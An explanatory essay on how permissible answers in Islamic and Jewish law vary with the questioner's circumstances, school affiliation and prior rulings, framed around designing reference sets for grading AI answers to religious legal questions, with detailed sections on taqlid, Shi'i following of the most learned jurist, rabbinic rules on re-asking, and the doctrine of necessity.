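# Permissible legal answer sets that depend on the questioner's circumstances

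## What is a set of permissible answers, and how can the questioner change it?

Islamic law and Jewish law cover worship, food, marriage, trade and most other parts of daily life. A believer who is unsure what to do asks a trained scholar. On many questions, scholars in both traditions accept several answers as valid, and which of them a person may act on can depend on that person's situation, such as illness, danger, heavy loss or urgent need. The set of permissible answers to a question consists of the answers that the tradition accepts for that person in that situation.

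Believers now put such questions to AI systems too. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026), a test of Islamic knowledge for large language models (the systems behind chatbots), says that millions of people consult these models on Islamic topics. Anyone who tests a model has to decide beforehand which answers count as correct. A tester who ignores the questioner's situation will reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones.

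### Who asks, who answers, and why several answers can stand

In Islam the jurist who answers is a mufti and his answer is a fatwa, which, unlike a judge's verdict, does not bind the questioner. Muftis draw on fiqh, the body of rulings that jurists have derived from the Quran, from reports of the Prophet Muhammad's words and deeds, and from other sources. As the Yaqeen Institute's *What is a Madhhab?* points out, Islam has no church-like body with authority to fix the meaning of scripture. Interpretation therefore fell to scholars collectively, and the great majority followed a madhhab, or school of law. The four major Sunni schools are the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali. They often agree, and where they differ Sunni Muslims recognise all four as equally valid. Abdelaal and colleagues give the example of praying the five daily prayers in congregation, which is a duty of the community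 as a whole in the Shafi'i school, a duty of each individual in the Hanbali school, and a recommended act in the Maliki school.

A posek is a rabbi who decides questions of Jewish law, or halakha, and often replies in writing. According to the Talmud, the central record of rabbinic debate, the followers of two sages, Hillel and Shammai, argued for three years over whose opinion was law. A divine voice ended the argument by declaring that "both these and those are the words of the living God", but that the law follows the school of Hillel. Sefaria's *These and Those* includes a translation of the passage.

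So practice in Jewish law usually follows one opinion, while the losing opinion remains a legitimate teaching. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Majority Rule*, the law follows the majority of scholars, and a sage who disagrees may keep saying so but may not instruct others to act on his view. Joseph Caro, author of the Shulhan Arukh, the most authoritative code, generally adopted any position shared by at least two of three great predecessors. The compilers of the Mishnah, the early rabbinic collection on which the Talmud comments, still recorded minority opinions, and one reason they gave was that a later court might wish to rule by them. However, some medieval authorities held that when the minority are the better scholars, the two sides are equal and a person may follow either.

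Lichtenstein (2002), in *The Human and Social Factor in Halakha*, concludes from this history that a posek can return to the minority opinion in a crisis, because the tradition set it aside by procedure and did not dismiss it as an error.

### The grader and the reference set

A grader is a person or AI model that marks answers, such as a scholar with a marking sheet or a second model instructed to compare answers. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) used a model for most of the marking. The model received a reference answer and the answer under test, and returned a yes or no for correctness and a rating from 1 to 3 for closeness of meaning. The reference set is the list of one or more answers that the grader accepts as correct for a question.

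Abdelaal and colleagues argue that marking answers as simply right or wrong does not suffice for fiqh, because a model that answers by one school when the marker expected another has made no mistake. One remedy is for the questioner to name the school. For example, Atif and colleagues include a question about the funeral prayer for a person whose body is elsewhere. Hanafi and Maliki jurists hold that the law does not prescribe this prayer, while Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists hold that it does, so naming a school leaves only one of the two positions. Naming a school settles questions about doctrine, but two followers of the same school can still ask the same thing and need different answers.

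### Ruling and fatwa

Atif and colleagues tested only rulings, which they define as the established positions of the schools. They excluded fatwas because they considered them more specific and more flexible to context. A ruling in this sense is the same for everyone who asks, but a fatwa may differ from one questioner to another.

*What is fatwa?*, published by Egypt's official fatwa body, Dar Al-Ifta, describes four stages in issuing a fatwa. The mufti first forms a full picture of the case and asks the questioner about it. He then assigns the case to the right branch of the law, derives the ruling from the sources, and applies that ruling to the facts he has established. The questioner's situation matters in the first and last stages. A school's settled ruling belongs to the third stage, and a jurist can state it without knowing whether a particular questioner is ill or destitute.

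Dar Al-Ifta names four elements that can change a fatwa: time, place, people and prevailing conditions, which include a person's mental health and state of mind. A fatwa for an individual may rest on an exception for necessity, which ends when the circumstances behind it end. Some rulings do not change, such as the obligation to pray and fast, though new conditions may delay the implementation of even a definitive ruling.

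*Importance of Context in Religious Fatwas* quotes the medieval jurist al-Qarafi, who told muftis to ask a stranger about the customs of his region before answering him. Ibn al-Qayyim repeated the advice and added that a mufti who answers from books alone does more harm than a doctor who treats every patient from the same medical book, regardless of their land and constitution.

Jewish law has a similar division. Lichtenstein uses *pesak* for codifying the law, typically by adopting one position over others, and *pesika* for applying it to a concrete situation, often in a private meeting between inquirer and respondent. He also uses "differential pesak" to mean that a posek may give different answers to the same question, depending on the human and social circumstances.

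A text's label does not reliably show which of the two it contains. Skovgaard-Petersen's *A Typology of Fatwas* (2015) describes several types of fatwa, some of which have little to do with any individual. Scholars of the schools preserved fatwas for their doctrinal interest, including one on whether prayer is obligatory when a parrot has given the call to prayer. A mufti who publishes in a newspaper or online avoids individual circumstances because he is writing for everyone. A private fatwa, which the mufti can fit to the believer who asks, is often spoken and generally lost. A tester who fills a reference set from an online fatwa archive will therefore tend to collect answers meant for the general public. Lichtenstein notes the opposite hazard in Jewish law, where a decision that a posek issued for special circumstances may later enter the literature as a precedent.

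Writers also use the terms differently. The Arabic word *hukm* can mean a judge's verdict or, as Skovgaard-Petersen observes, a ruling that a mufti pronounces. A Shi'i explanation, *Difference between hukm and fatwa*, reverses the terms, making the fatwa the universal rule and the hukm the order that takes prevailing conditions into account. It is safer to distinguish the two by function, so that a ruling is a school's settled position and a fatwa is the answer to one person, whatever a writer calls them.

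### The notation and the three operations

The reference set R(q, f, c) contains the valid answers to question q in legal framework f under circumstances c. The framework is a tradition and, where it matters, a school within it, such as Hanafi law. It stays fixed while c varies. For a questioner with no special circumstances, c = c₀, and R(q, f, c₀) is the base set.

Even when f is fixed, the set can include opinions from outside f. Dar Al-Ifta's *An Introduction to the Fiqh of Muslim Minorities* concerns Muslims who live among non-Muslim majorities, whose situation can compel a mufti to answer against the established opinion of his own school. If Hanafi doctrine itself lets a person in circumstances c act on an outside opinion, that opinion belongs in R(q, Hanafi, c).

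Set R(q, f, c) beside the base set. If c has no bearing on the question, the two are the same. Otherwise there are three possibilities:

- *Widen*: R(q, f, c) holds the whole base set and something more. A person in urgent need may rely on a lenient opinion that the majority rejected, and may still follow the stricter one.
- *Narrow*: R(q, f, c) holds only part of the base set. If a tradition obliges a layperson to keep to one authority, the answers of other authorities drop out for that person.
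- *Replace*: at least one answer leaves the base set and a different one comes in. A healthy adult must fast in Ramadan, while a person whose illness fasting would worsen should break the fast.

A strict answer remains acceptable when the set of permissible answers is widened, but becomes wrong when the set is replaced. Lichtenstein reports an example of replacement from the Hafets Hayyim, a rabbinic authority, concerning the Shema, a daily recitation that a person may not ordinarily interrupt. The Hafets Hayyim held that where the law allows an interruption for the sake of honour, the interruption is mandatory. A grader that treated "do not interrupt" as the safe answer in such a case would be rewarding a mistake.

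A conditional reference set is the set R(q, f, c) that matches the circumstances c given in the question. A pooled reference set, ⋃ᶜ R(q, f, c), combines the sets for every possible c, and the grader uses it whatever the questioner says. With a pooled set, a model that tells a healthy person to break the Ramadan fast gets full marks, because the set includes answers that are permissible only in other circumstances.

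### Which facts count as circumstances

The entry c is for facts that suspend a rule or determine which of several opinions a person may follow. Most facts in a legal question do neither, so they are part of q. For example, the amount of a debt changes how much a borrower must repay, but the same rule applies to small and large debts.

Lichtenstein describes two ways that human need changes a decision in Jewish law. The first is through factors the law already recognises, with danger to life at the top, followed by pain, financial hardship, social harmony and human dignity. He argues that the presence of one of these factors makes cases that look identical legally different. In the second, the cases are formally the same, but the posek still chooses a different opinion because this person's need is pressing. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Before Sinai* makes the same distinction. For a grader, both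 belong in c, since either can change the accepted answers while the act in question stays the same.

The two sorts of fact are hard to separate because a single story usually contains both. Lichtenstein discusses a kohen, a man of priestly descent, who has fallen in love with a divorcee, whom Jewish law forbids him to marry. His descent and her divorce are ordinary terms of the rule, so they go into q. The couple's distress goes into c, but it may not change the set of permissible answers. Lichtenstein imagines a posek who feels for them and regrets that the law offers no way out. Putting a fact in c means only that it could alter the set, and the law of f determines whether it does.

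### Three kinds of accepted answer

An accepted answer may state what the school teaches, permit this person to act, or advise on the better course. The questioner's need can change what is permitted without changing what the school teaches. Suppose most authorities forbid an act, a minority permit it, and the questioner is in desperate need. "The accepted law forbids this" is still true, but "You may rely on the lenient opinion", which was false for this person before the need arose, may now be true. Similarly, when a mufti gives a member of a Muslim minority an answer that contradicts the established opinion of his school, that opinion remains the established one.

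Advice can differ from both doctrine and permission. Skovgaard-Petersen retells a case that the anthropologist Hussein Agrama witnessed, in which a mufti recommended masturbation to a man as a lesser evil, to keep him from an affair with a married woman. The issue in such a consultation, Skovgaard-Petersen writes, is less whether the practice is permitted or forbidden in general than what the particular believer "can and should do". A grader would therefore be wrong to read the mufti's reply as a report of his school's doctrine. A scholar may also tell a person in need that he may follow the lenient opinion and still think that he would do better to keep to the strict one.

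The wording of q therefore has to show which kind of answer the questioner wants. "What does the Hanafi school hold about this?" calls for a statement of teaching, and no hardship in c should alter the reference set. "May I do this?" calls for a permission, and "What should I do?" for advice. The common form "What is the ruling on this?", which Abdelaal and colleagues use for 800 of their questions, is less clear when a particular person asks it. A student who asks it is requesting doctrine, while a patient who mentions her illness is probably asking what she herself may do.

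## Must a layperson follow one authority?

The four Sunni schools accept one another's rulings as valid, but many Sunni jurists hold that an ordinary believer may act on the rulings of only one school. These positions are compatible because an opinion's validity depends on the scholar who reached it, while permission to act on it can also depend on who is asking. For example, a Shafi'i jurist can respect a Hanafi ruling on prayer and still tell a Shafi'i layman not to follow it. The layman then has fewer permissible answers, and sometimes only one.

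Muslim jurists discuss this question under *taqlid*, which means following a jurist's ruling without examining its proofs. Al-Nawawi (d. 1277), a Shafi'i jurist of Damascus, set out the layperson's duties in a chapter translated as *The Etiquettes of a Fatwā* (2019). Anyone not qualified to give fatwas must ask someone who is, even if that requires travel. Jurists disagreed about how freely a layperson may choose whom to ask.

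### Any mufti, the better mufti, or one school

When a town has several qualified muftis, the Iraqi Shafi'i jurists let a layperson ask any of them, since all are qualified and laypeople are not required to compare scholars. Ibn Surayj and al-Qaffal al-Marwazi require the layperson to look for the most learned, because even a layperson can make enquiries about a scholar. Al-Nawawi sides with the Iraqis, citing the practice of the early Muslims. Ibn al-Salah (d. 1245), whose book al-Nawawi summarises, adds that a layperson who learns which mufti is more trustworthy must follow that one.

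The choice is harder when two muftis have already given a layperson opposite answers. Al-Nawawi lists five views among Shafi'i jurists: take the stricter answer, take the more lenient one, follow the more learned and careful mufti, ask another mufti and go with the answer he supports, or choose either answer. Al-Sam'ani the Elder favoured following the more learned mufti. Abu Ishaq al-Shirazi and al-Khatib al-Baghdadi left the layperson free to choose.

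Ibn al-Salah wanted the layperson to follow a fixed order of steps when two muftis disagree. The layperson first compares them and follows the more reliable one. If he cannot tell which is more reliable, he asks another mufti. If that is impossible, and one mufti has called the act unlawful while the other permits it, he avoids the act. Ibn al-Salah allowed a free choice only when the two are equal in every respect, which he regarded as a rare case of necessity.

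Al-Nawawi considers this position weak and prefers free choice. He argues that a layperson's only duty is to follow a qualified scholar, and that following either mufti fulfils it. He also answers an analogy with the direction of prayer, where al-Shafi'i, the founder of the school, had favoured following the better guide when people disagree. Al-Nawawi replies that the direction of prayer has physical signs, which make the right answer easier to recognise than in a fatwa, where the signs are not tangible. He also sees no great difference between qualified scholars.

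Other jurists tied the layperson to a school. Al-Qaffal held that a layperson has a school and may not go against it. His opponents replied that only someone who knows a school's proofs can belong to it, so a man who calls himself a Shafi'i may still put his question to a Hanafi. Al-Kiya al-Harrasi required a person with no affiliation to adopt a school and keep to it whether its rulings are easy or strict. He must choose it on the merits, not merely because he likes it best or his parents followed it. He cannot choose one of the Prophet's Companions, since none of them left a complete, written body of law. The chapter, which is by a Shafi'i author, then recommends the Shafi'i school.

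Ibn Taymiyya (d. 1328), a Hanbali jurist of Damascus, rejected the duty to keep to one school. He was asked about a man who said he followed no school but the Quran and the Prophet's example, and whose critics called anyone without a school a devil. In his reply, translated in Simply Salafiyyah's *Shaykhul Islam on Which Madh'hab to Follow* (2025), Ibn Taymiyya wrote that people owe obedience only to God and the Messenger. A Muslim who needs a ruling should ask a scholar of any school who he believes will answer by God's law. A person who cannot learn the law any other way may follow one scholar's school, but nobody has to follow one scholar in everything.

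### The early Muslims and the argument from desire

Ibn al-Qayyim, Ibn Taymiyya's student, used history to argue against a duty to follow one school. In a passage quoted by IslamQA, he challenges his opponents to name anyone in the first three generations of Islam who followed a single man's school, and he calls the practice an innovation of the fourth Islamic century (roughly the tenth century CE).

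Defenders of the duty to follow one school largely accept that early laypeople were free to ask different scholars. According to the case for one school in al-Nawawi's chapter, they had this freedom because nobody had yet worked out and organised the schools. Ibn Hajar al-Haytami, a later Shafi'i, gave the same answer. He is quoted in a compiler's notes to a 1987 resolution of the Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of scholars that met in Mecca. The resolution defends the four schools and calls their differences a mercy, but it does not oblige a layperson to keep to one. The compiler argues for that duty in his notes, and of the two opinions that al-Nawawi reports, he quotes only the one that requires a single school.

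If the early Muslims did without schools of law, defenders of the schools must explain why later Muslims need them. The fullest explanation comes from the Maliki jurist al-Shatibi (d. 1388), whose discussion Rahman summarises in *Imām al-Shāṭibī’s Argument for the Necessity of Following One Madhhab*. Al-Shatibi starts by claiming that when jurists disagree, only one of them has found what God intended, though God excuses the others for an honest error. A layperson cannot examine the proofs, so a jurist's verdict serves him as a text of scripture serves a jurist. A jurist who finds two texts in conflict must work out which is stronger before he acts, and a layperson who hears two conflicting verdicts must likewise work out which jurist is more learned and more pious.

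Al-Shatibi then argues that letting the layperson simply choose would defeat the law's purpose of freeing people from the rule of their desires, since a person who picks among verdicts without weighing the jurists has only his desires to guide him. Obligation would also disappear wherever jurists disagree. If one jurist requires an act and another does not, a person free to follow either has no duty to perform it. Al-Shatibi concludes that a layperson must follow one school in full, and that if he changes school he must change completely. He and other jurists particularly feared the practice of collecting the easiest opinion from every school.

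This argument is effective against a person who picks whichever ruling suits him. It is less effective against Ibn Taymiyya's questioner, who asks a scholar because he trusts him, or against someone who follows the more learned mufti on each occasion. Both could end up with rulings from several schools without having followed their desires. Al-Shatibi and al-Nawawi disagree about what laypeople can judge. Al-Shatibi believes laypeople can compare scholars even though they cannot compare the scholars' proofs, while al-Nawawi thinks the comparison is too uncertain to impose as a duty.

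Al-Shatibi also makes the duty depend on what the questioner knows. A layperson who knows only one jurist's opinion on a matter may follow it, and must weigh jurists only once he learns that they disagree. On al-Shatibi's view, an AI system that lists several schools' rulings for someone who had heard only one may therefore give that person a new duty.

### The most learned jurist in Twelver Shi'i law

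In Twelver Shi'ism, the largest branch of Shi'i Islam, a layperson follows a particular jurist. According to WikiShia, most Shi'i jurists require laypeople to follow the most learned jurist, although a minority leave this optional. Leading jurists publish manuals of their rulings for their followers.

*Islamic Laws*, a manual by Ali al-Sistani of Najaf in Iraq, describes three ways to meet one's legal duties. A person can derive the law from its sources if he is a *mujtahid*, a jurist qualified to do so. He can also follow a mujtahid, or practise precaution, which means acting so that he has certainly done his duty whichever jurist is right. For example, if some jurists call an act unlawful and others do not, the cautious person avoids it. In his *Summary of the Rules of Worship*, Sistani adds that precaution requires a lot of legal knowledge and is sometimes impossible, so following a jurist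 is the best option for most people.

A person who knows, even vaguely, that jurists disagree on matters he often encounters must follow the most learned of them. He can identify that jurist through his own expertise, through an expert he trusts, or through wide acknowledgement among scholars. If two are equally learned, he follows the one who is more careful in reaching his opinions. If he cannot tell which is more careful, he may usually choose between them.

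For Twelvers, a jurist must be alive when a person begins to follow him. If he later dies, his followers stay with him provided he was more learned than any living jurist, and otherwise move to the most learned living one. Sunni practice differs, and al-Nawawi allows people to follow a dead jurist because, as he puts it, schools do not die with their founders. For a Twelver questioner, c, the circumstances of the question, should therefore include the name of the jurist she follows. The correct answer can change when that jurist dies or another becomes more learned.

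Once her jurist has given a fatwa on a matter, she may not act on anyone else's. However, jurists do not give a fatwa on everything. Sometimes a jurist states only that people should do something "based on precaution", which Sistani calls an obligatory precaution. The follower then has more freedom, and she can work out her options as follows:

1. She looks up what her jurist wrote. If it is a fatwa, she follows it. If he adds a precaution to a fatwa, the extra step is recommended but optional. Sistani's example is a jurist who rules that one wash in a large quantity of water purifies a utensil and adds that, as a precaution, people should wash it three times. One wash is enough.
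2. If her jurist gives no fatwa and writes only "based on precaution", she has an obligatory precaution. Sistani treats phrases such as "this is problematic" and "this is a matter of deliberation" in the same way.
3. She may then do what the precaution requires, or turn to the next most learned jurist and follow his fatwa instead. She may not skip him for a less learned jurist whose answer she prefers.

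Sistani illustrates the last step with the daily prayers. Suppose the most learned jurist writes that, based on precaution, a worshipper must recite a complete chapter of the Quran after the opening chapter. His follower can recite it, or she can consult the next most learned jurist and omit the second chapter if he considers the opening one sufficient. Such a ruling is called an obligatory precaution, and it leaves her more options than a fatwa would. A grader who takes "obligatory" literally and accepts only "you must recite it" will reject a correct answer.

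On one view, a layperson who has already followed a less learned jurist must bring his practice into line with the most learned jurist's rulings and, where possible, make up acts of worship that went against them. A writer at Iqra Online finds no proof for this and argues that acts based on a less learned jurist's rulings remain valid. Whether a layperson may follow such a jurist can therefore have a different answer from whether his past prayers count.

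### Jewish law and the rabbi already asked

The usual source for the advice to have a regular rabbi is a maxim in the Mishnah, "make for yourself a teacher" (Avot 1:6). Avot 1:16 repeats it and adds "and remove yourself from doubt." Maimonides, the twelfth-century codifier, read the first line as advice about study and the second as advice to have someone to rely on for what is forbidden and permitted. Neither line forbids asking anyone else. That restriction comes from the authority of the local rabbi and the effect of a ruling already received.

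The local rabbi is the *mara d'atra*, the master of the place. *Appealing a Halachic Decision*, in the modern handbook Gray Matter III, says that he may reverse a ruling that another rabbi issued in violation of his jurisdiction, and that apparently even a greater scholar may not reverse the local rabbi's own rulings. Ovadia Yosef, a twentieth-century Sephardic chief rabbi of Israel, extended the idea to a whole community by regarding Joseph Caro as the local rabbi of all Sephardic Jews. If a rabbi gives a Sephardic Jew an answer that follows Ashkenazic authorities against Caro, another rabbi may overturn it. Being Sephardic therefore narrows the permissible answers much as belonging to a school of law does in Islam.

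The rule about earlier rulings comes from the Talmud (Avodah Zarah 7a), which says that a person who has asked a sage about something and heard that it is forbidden may not ask another sage to permit it. *Don't Tread On Me* (The Jewish Press, 2018) collects some of the reasons commentators gave. Rashi was concerned for the dignity of the first sage. The Ran added that contradictory rulings would make it look as if there were two Torahs. The Ritva held that the sage's pronouncement itself makes the item forbidden. The Ra'avad compared the questioner to someone who has taken a vow, since by asking he accepts the answer as binding.

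The sources disagree about whom the rule restricts. One passage in Tosafot, the medieval commentary printed beside the Talmud, applies the ban to the second rabbi and lets the questioner ask as often as he likes. In another, Tosafot forbid him to ask again only if he hides the earlier ruling. Moses Isserles, whose sixteenth-century glosses adapt Caro's Shulhan Arukh to Ashkenazic practice, also allows a second enquiry if the questioner discloses the first (Dose of Halacha, 2022). But Isserles bars the second rabbi from permitting "through his own reasoning" what the first prohibited (Yoreh De'ah 242:31, translated by Talmudology).

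There are exceptions. Rabbi Kaganoff (2013), in *Would You Like One Day or Two?*, separates three degrees of disagreement:

- If the first ruling contradicts accepted law or rests on false information, the second rabbi may tell the questioner so, and the ruling has no force.
- If the second rabbi thinks he can prove a less obvious mistake, he takes his proof to the first rabbi, who may withdraw the ruling.
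- If he disagrees but can prove nothing, he says nothing to the questioner, who must keep to the first ruling.

In the Talmud, a woman named Yalta showed a sage some blood, and he ruled that it made her ritually impure. She went to a second sage, who at first upheld the ruling. He declared her pure after she told him that the first sage had always permitted blood of that shade and seemed to have had trouble with his eyes that day.

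Rabbis also dispute whether a greater scholar may overrule a lesser one on a matter of judgement. The Arukh HaShulhan, a nineteenth-century code, leans towards allowing it, but Ovadia Yosef forbids it. A ruling by an unqualified person has no force. Isserles limits a ruling to the specific instance, so someone told that one pot is forbidden may ask any rabbi about the next. Rabbi Abraham, in *A Sage Who Forbade*, also confines the rule to the specific case and suspects that the sages adopted it as a matter of policy, to keep people from treating Jewish law with contempt.

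The two main explanations of the rule lead to different results when the first answer was lenient. If the rule protects the first rabbi's dignity, asking again insults him whether he forbade or permitted. If it applies because his words created a prohibition, a lenient answer created none and the questioner may ask someone else. Kaganoff reports that most authorities take the latter view, while Isserles applies the rule to lenient rulings as well. The rule covers questions that have no stricter side, such as which blessing to say over a food, only if its purpose is to protect dignity.

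Kaganoff's own case involved a student in Israel who did not know whether to keep one day of a festival, as residents do, or two, as Jews abroad do. A man she was visiting told her to keep one. Her teacher then sent her to a seminary rabbi, who said two. Kaganoff, who received the question after Passover had begun, concluded that she must keep two days that Passover, because most authorities allow a second question after a lenient answer but hold the questioner to the second answer if it is stricter. On that view, she can never get a more lenient ruling by asking more rabbis. She may ask the question anew at the next festival.

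Rabbis disagree about whether a questioner should leave with a single answer. In *A Look at Leniency and Stringency and at Halakhic Ruling*, Abraham compares the posek to a doctor, who explains the options and their drawbacks and leaves the decision to the patient. He argues that a posek should set out all the legitimate opinions, even when he favours one, unless only one is reasonable or the questioner is in no state to decide. By this standard, a good answer to someone who has not yet asked anyone would often list several opinions.

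### One question, four answers

A Sunni Muslim might ask, "Should I recite the opening chapter of the Quran myself when I pray behind an imam?" The Shafi'i school requires it in every prayer, and the Hanafi school forbids it. The Maliki school recommends it when the imam recites quietly and discourages it when he recites aloud. The Hanbali school recommends it when the imam recites quietly and, when he recites aloud, during his pauses. The framework f is Sunni law as a whole, so the questioner's school and any fatwa he has received belong in c.

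| Questioner | If he may ask any qualified mufti | If he must keep to one school |
|---|---|---|
| Has no school and has asked nobody | All four answers | The answer of the school he adopts |
| Follows the Shafi'i school | All four answers | "Yes, in every prayer" |
| Has no school, and a Maliki mufti has answered him | Usually all four, since he may ask again | The answer of the school he adopts, Maliki or not |

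Someone who has already received a fatwa may no longer be free to choose the other three answers, even if he has not joined a school. According to Ibn al-Salah, he must follow the Maliki mufti if there is no other mufti to ask, if he finds this one more learned and trustworthy, if a second mufti agrees, or if a ruler enforces the fatwa. Al-Sam'ani preferred to treat the fatwa as binding once the questioner feels it is sound. Both tests differ from the Jewish rule, under which a rabbi's "forbidden" normally settles the case whether or not the questioner is convinced.

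Ibn al-Salah's ordered steps can fail to settle this question if all four muftis answer at once. The questioner can follow the most reliable mufti. If he cannot tell who that is, the advice to avoid what might be unlawful does not help, because one school forbids the recitation and another forbids omitting it. A grader therefore cannot default to the strictest answer as the safe one.

If the questioner follows the Shafi'i school, the reference set contains either four answers or one, depending on which jurists' view of taqlid the grader accepts. Stating the questioner's school does not settle this, because al-Qaffal and his opponents disagree about whether a layperson's school binds him at all. The writer of the reference set must choose a position on that dispute and record it.

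## When does necessity permit what is normally forbidden?

All four Sunni schools forbid pork, so a Muslim who asks about it will get the same answer from a mufti of any of these schools. The answer changes if he is starving and has nothing else to eat. Jurists call his situation *darura*, or necessity, which means a threat grave enough to permit what Islamic law normally forbids. Each school has this exception, so it can change the permissible answers even for someone who must keep to a single authority. IslamQA's *Permissibility of haraam things in the case of necessity* (2021) counts it among the principles on which scholars agree, and WikiShia's *Rule of Necessity* describes a similar rule in Shi'i law.

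### The verses and the maxims

The main texts are about food. Quran 2:173 forbids carrion, blood and pork, but says that a person who eats them out of necessity, "without wilful disobedience, nor transgressing due limits", is free from guilt. Quran 5:3 repeats the prohibition in more detail and, in the translation on Alim, makes an exception for "whoever is compelled by extreme hunger". Quran 6:119 makes a general exception for necessity without mentioning hunger.

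Early definitions stayed close to these verses. *Necessity in Islamic Law* (Al-Mutairi, 1997), a study of the four Sunni schools, quotes the Hanafi jurist al-Jassas (d. 981), who defined necessity as the fear of injury to life or limb from not eating. But jurists also appealed to necessity in cases unrelated to hunger, for instance to allow burying several people in one grave after many deaths, or accepting the testimony of women alone on matters that men do not witness. Modern jurists have widened the definition to fit this practice. It now usually covers a serious threat to any of the five things Islamic law exists to protect: religion, life, reason, offspring and property.

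Jurists condensed the rules of necessity into legal maxims, which Shaham (2020), in *Legal Maxims (qawāʿid fiqhiyya) in Yūsuf al-Qaraḍāwī’s Jurisprudence and Fatwas*, describes as concise statements that capture the objectives of the law. The best-known collection opens the Majalla, the Ottoman civil code of the 1870s, which draws on Hanafi law. In the English translation *maxims of islamic jurisprudence*, five articles matter most here:

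- Article 21: "Necessity renders prohibited things permissible."
- Article 22: the permission is only as large as the necessity.
- Article 23: something that an excuse makes permissible stops being permissible when the excuse disappears.
- Article 32: the law deals with a want, public or private, so as "to meet the exigencies of the case".
- Article 33: one person's necessity leaves other people's rights intact.

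The importance of article 32 is easy to miss from its wording. Al-Mutairi translates the same maxim much more strongly, as a rule that need, public or private, should be treated as a case of necessity. Article 46 concerns a conflict between a reason for allowing a transaction and an obstacle to it, such as an owner's wish to sell something that he has already pledged to a creditor. In this translation, the article gives preference to the prohibition "when prohibition and necessity conflict", which seems to cancel article 21, but the Arabic does not use the word *darura* (necessity).

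### The conditions

Jurists require the danger to be certain or very likely, not imagined. A man who knows from experience, or from a reliable doctor, that fasting will make him seriously ill may skip the fast without trying it first, and he does not have to be close to death. The modern jurist Mustafa al-Zarqa, quoted by Az-Zuḥaylī (2015), in *Understanding Ḍarūrah and Ḥājjah and Their General Rules*, thought it enough that abstaining would cause unbearable weakness or damage a person's health. Al-Mutairi illustrates the limit with Quran 4:97–98, in which people who remained under persecution plead that they were weak, and angels ask why they did not emigrate. The verses excuse only those who had no means of leaving. The commentator al-Razi remarked that a person may believe he cannot leave a beloved country when in fact he can. If the danger is imaginary, the permission does not apply and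 only the base set of answers remains.

Necessity also requires that there be no lawful alternative. *What are the conditions for a situation to be considered*, from a Malaysian mufti's office, gives the example of a person who desperately needs a loan. He must choose one without interest, because Islamic lenders now offer such loans. As long as a lawful option is available, the forbidden one is not in the permissible set, however serious the danger.

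A person acting under necessity may do no more than the threat requires. If a stick will stop an attacker, the victim may not use a gun. Extreme hunger might excuse stealing a loaf of bread, but not a ton of flour. The schools disagree about how much carrion a starving person may eat. Most jurists allow enough to keep him alive until he finds lawful food, while the Maliki school lets him eat until he is full. The Hanbali jurist Ibn Qudama (d. 1223) allowed only enough to survive if the person expects to find food soon, but let him eat freely if his hunger will last, since otherwise he would soon be starving again. "Eat your fill" can therefore be a correct answer for a Maliki and a wrong one for a Hanbali who is an hour from a village. Al-Sa'di's commentary on 2:173, published by islamicstudies.info, adds that God forgives a starving person who misjudges when to stop.

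A person acting under necessity may not save himself by passing the harm to someone else. Under Article 25 of the Majalla, a person cannot remove an injury by committing a similar one. A starving man may not take the food of another starving man, and a man under threat of death may not kill an innocent person to save himself. Jurists apply the same rule to passengers on a sinking boat, who may not throw others overboard to lighten it.

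Property is different, because the person who takes it can pay for it later. An owner who does not need his food has a duty to give it to someone who is starving. If he will neither give it nor sell it at the market price, the starving person may take it by force. The Majalla's example under article 33 is a hungry person who eats another's bread and must later pay its value. Most jurists agree that payment is due, though some excuse those too poor to pay. Ibn al-Qayyim held that nobody owes anything, since Muslims have a duty to keep such a person alive. An answer based on the majority view is therefore incomplete if it permits taking the bread but omits the duty to pay.

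The permission ends when the threat does. Under article 23, a starving traveller who reaches a market goes back to the base set, even if he still has carrion in his bag. Ibn Taymiyya added a duty to bring the necessity to an end. For example, a bankrupt owes nothing beyond his means, but he must work to repay his debts. The exception needs no end date, unlike a ruling that an authority issues for a limited period.

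Jurists also disagree about whether wrongdoers may use the exception, because they interpret the words "without wilful disobedience" in 2:173 differently. Most think the words exclude anyone travelling to commit a crime, so a starving highway robber must repent before he may eat carrion. Others, including Hanafi jurists, think the phrase only forbids him to crave the food or eat too much of it. The Hanafi Abd al-Aziz al-Bukhari (d. 1330) called the majority's answer an empty fatwa, because a robber who ignores the law when he could safely obey it will hardly obey it when his life is at stake. Jurists on his side also argue that letting the robber starve is worse than the crime he has planned. For this question, the purpose of a journey belongs in c, the circumstances, although it doesn't affect how hungry the traveller is.

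### May, must, or better not

A *rukhsa*, or concession, is an easier rule that applies because of an excuse. The *azima* is the original rule for people who have no excuse. (Jurists also use *rukhsa* in a separate sense, for a lenient opinion.) Necessity is one of several sources of concessions. Travel is another, so a traveller may postpone the Ramadan fast even if his journey is comfortable.

A concession always makes a new answer acceptable, but it does not always leave the old one in place. Al-Mutairi reports that most jurists divide concessions into four kinds:

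- *Obligatory*: a person who will otherwise starve eats carrion. The old answer, "do not eat it", becomes wrong, so the set is replaced.
- *Recommended*: a traveller who finds fasting hard breaks the fast. Both answers are permissible, and a scholar would advise him to eat.
- *Merely permitted*: a buyer exchanges dried dates for fresh dates still on the palm, which the rules on usury would otherwise forbid. He may do so or not.
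- *Permitted but not the better course*: a person under threat of death speaks words of disbelief while keeping his faith. He may speak, but a scholar would advise him to refuse.

The last kind goes back to a story about two of the Prophet's Companions. Musaylima, a rival who claimed to be a prophet, threatened to kill them unless they acknowledged him. One refused and died, and the other said the words and went free. According to the report, the Prophet said that the first would receive a double reward and that the second had committed no sin. Hanafi jurists say that the words remain forbidden and compulsion removes only the blame, whereas starvation lifts the prohibition on carrion itself. So even when the concession applies, a question about Hanafi doctrine can have a different answer from a question about what a threatened person may do.

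Jurists disagree about whether a starving person must eat forbidden food. Those who consider it obligatory cite two verses, "make not your own hands contribute to your destruction" (2:195) and the command not to kill yourselves (4:29). Al-Sa'di concludes that a person who refuses and dies has sinned, because he has in effect killed himself. Others regard eating as optional. Ibn Qudama, who records both positions in *al-Mughni*, gives two arguments for this view. One is that a concession exists for a person's benefit, so he may decline it. The other is the example of Abdullah ibn Hudhafa, a Companion whom a Byzantine ruler locked up for three days with only pork and watered wine. He touched neither, and explained afterwards that necessity had made them lawful for him, but he did not want to give his captor the satisfaction.

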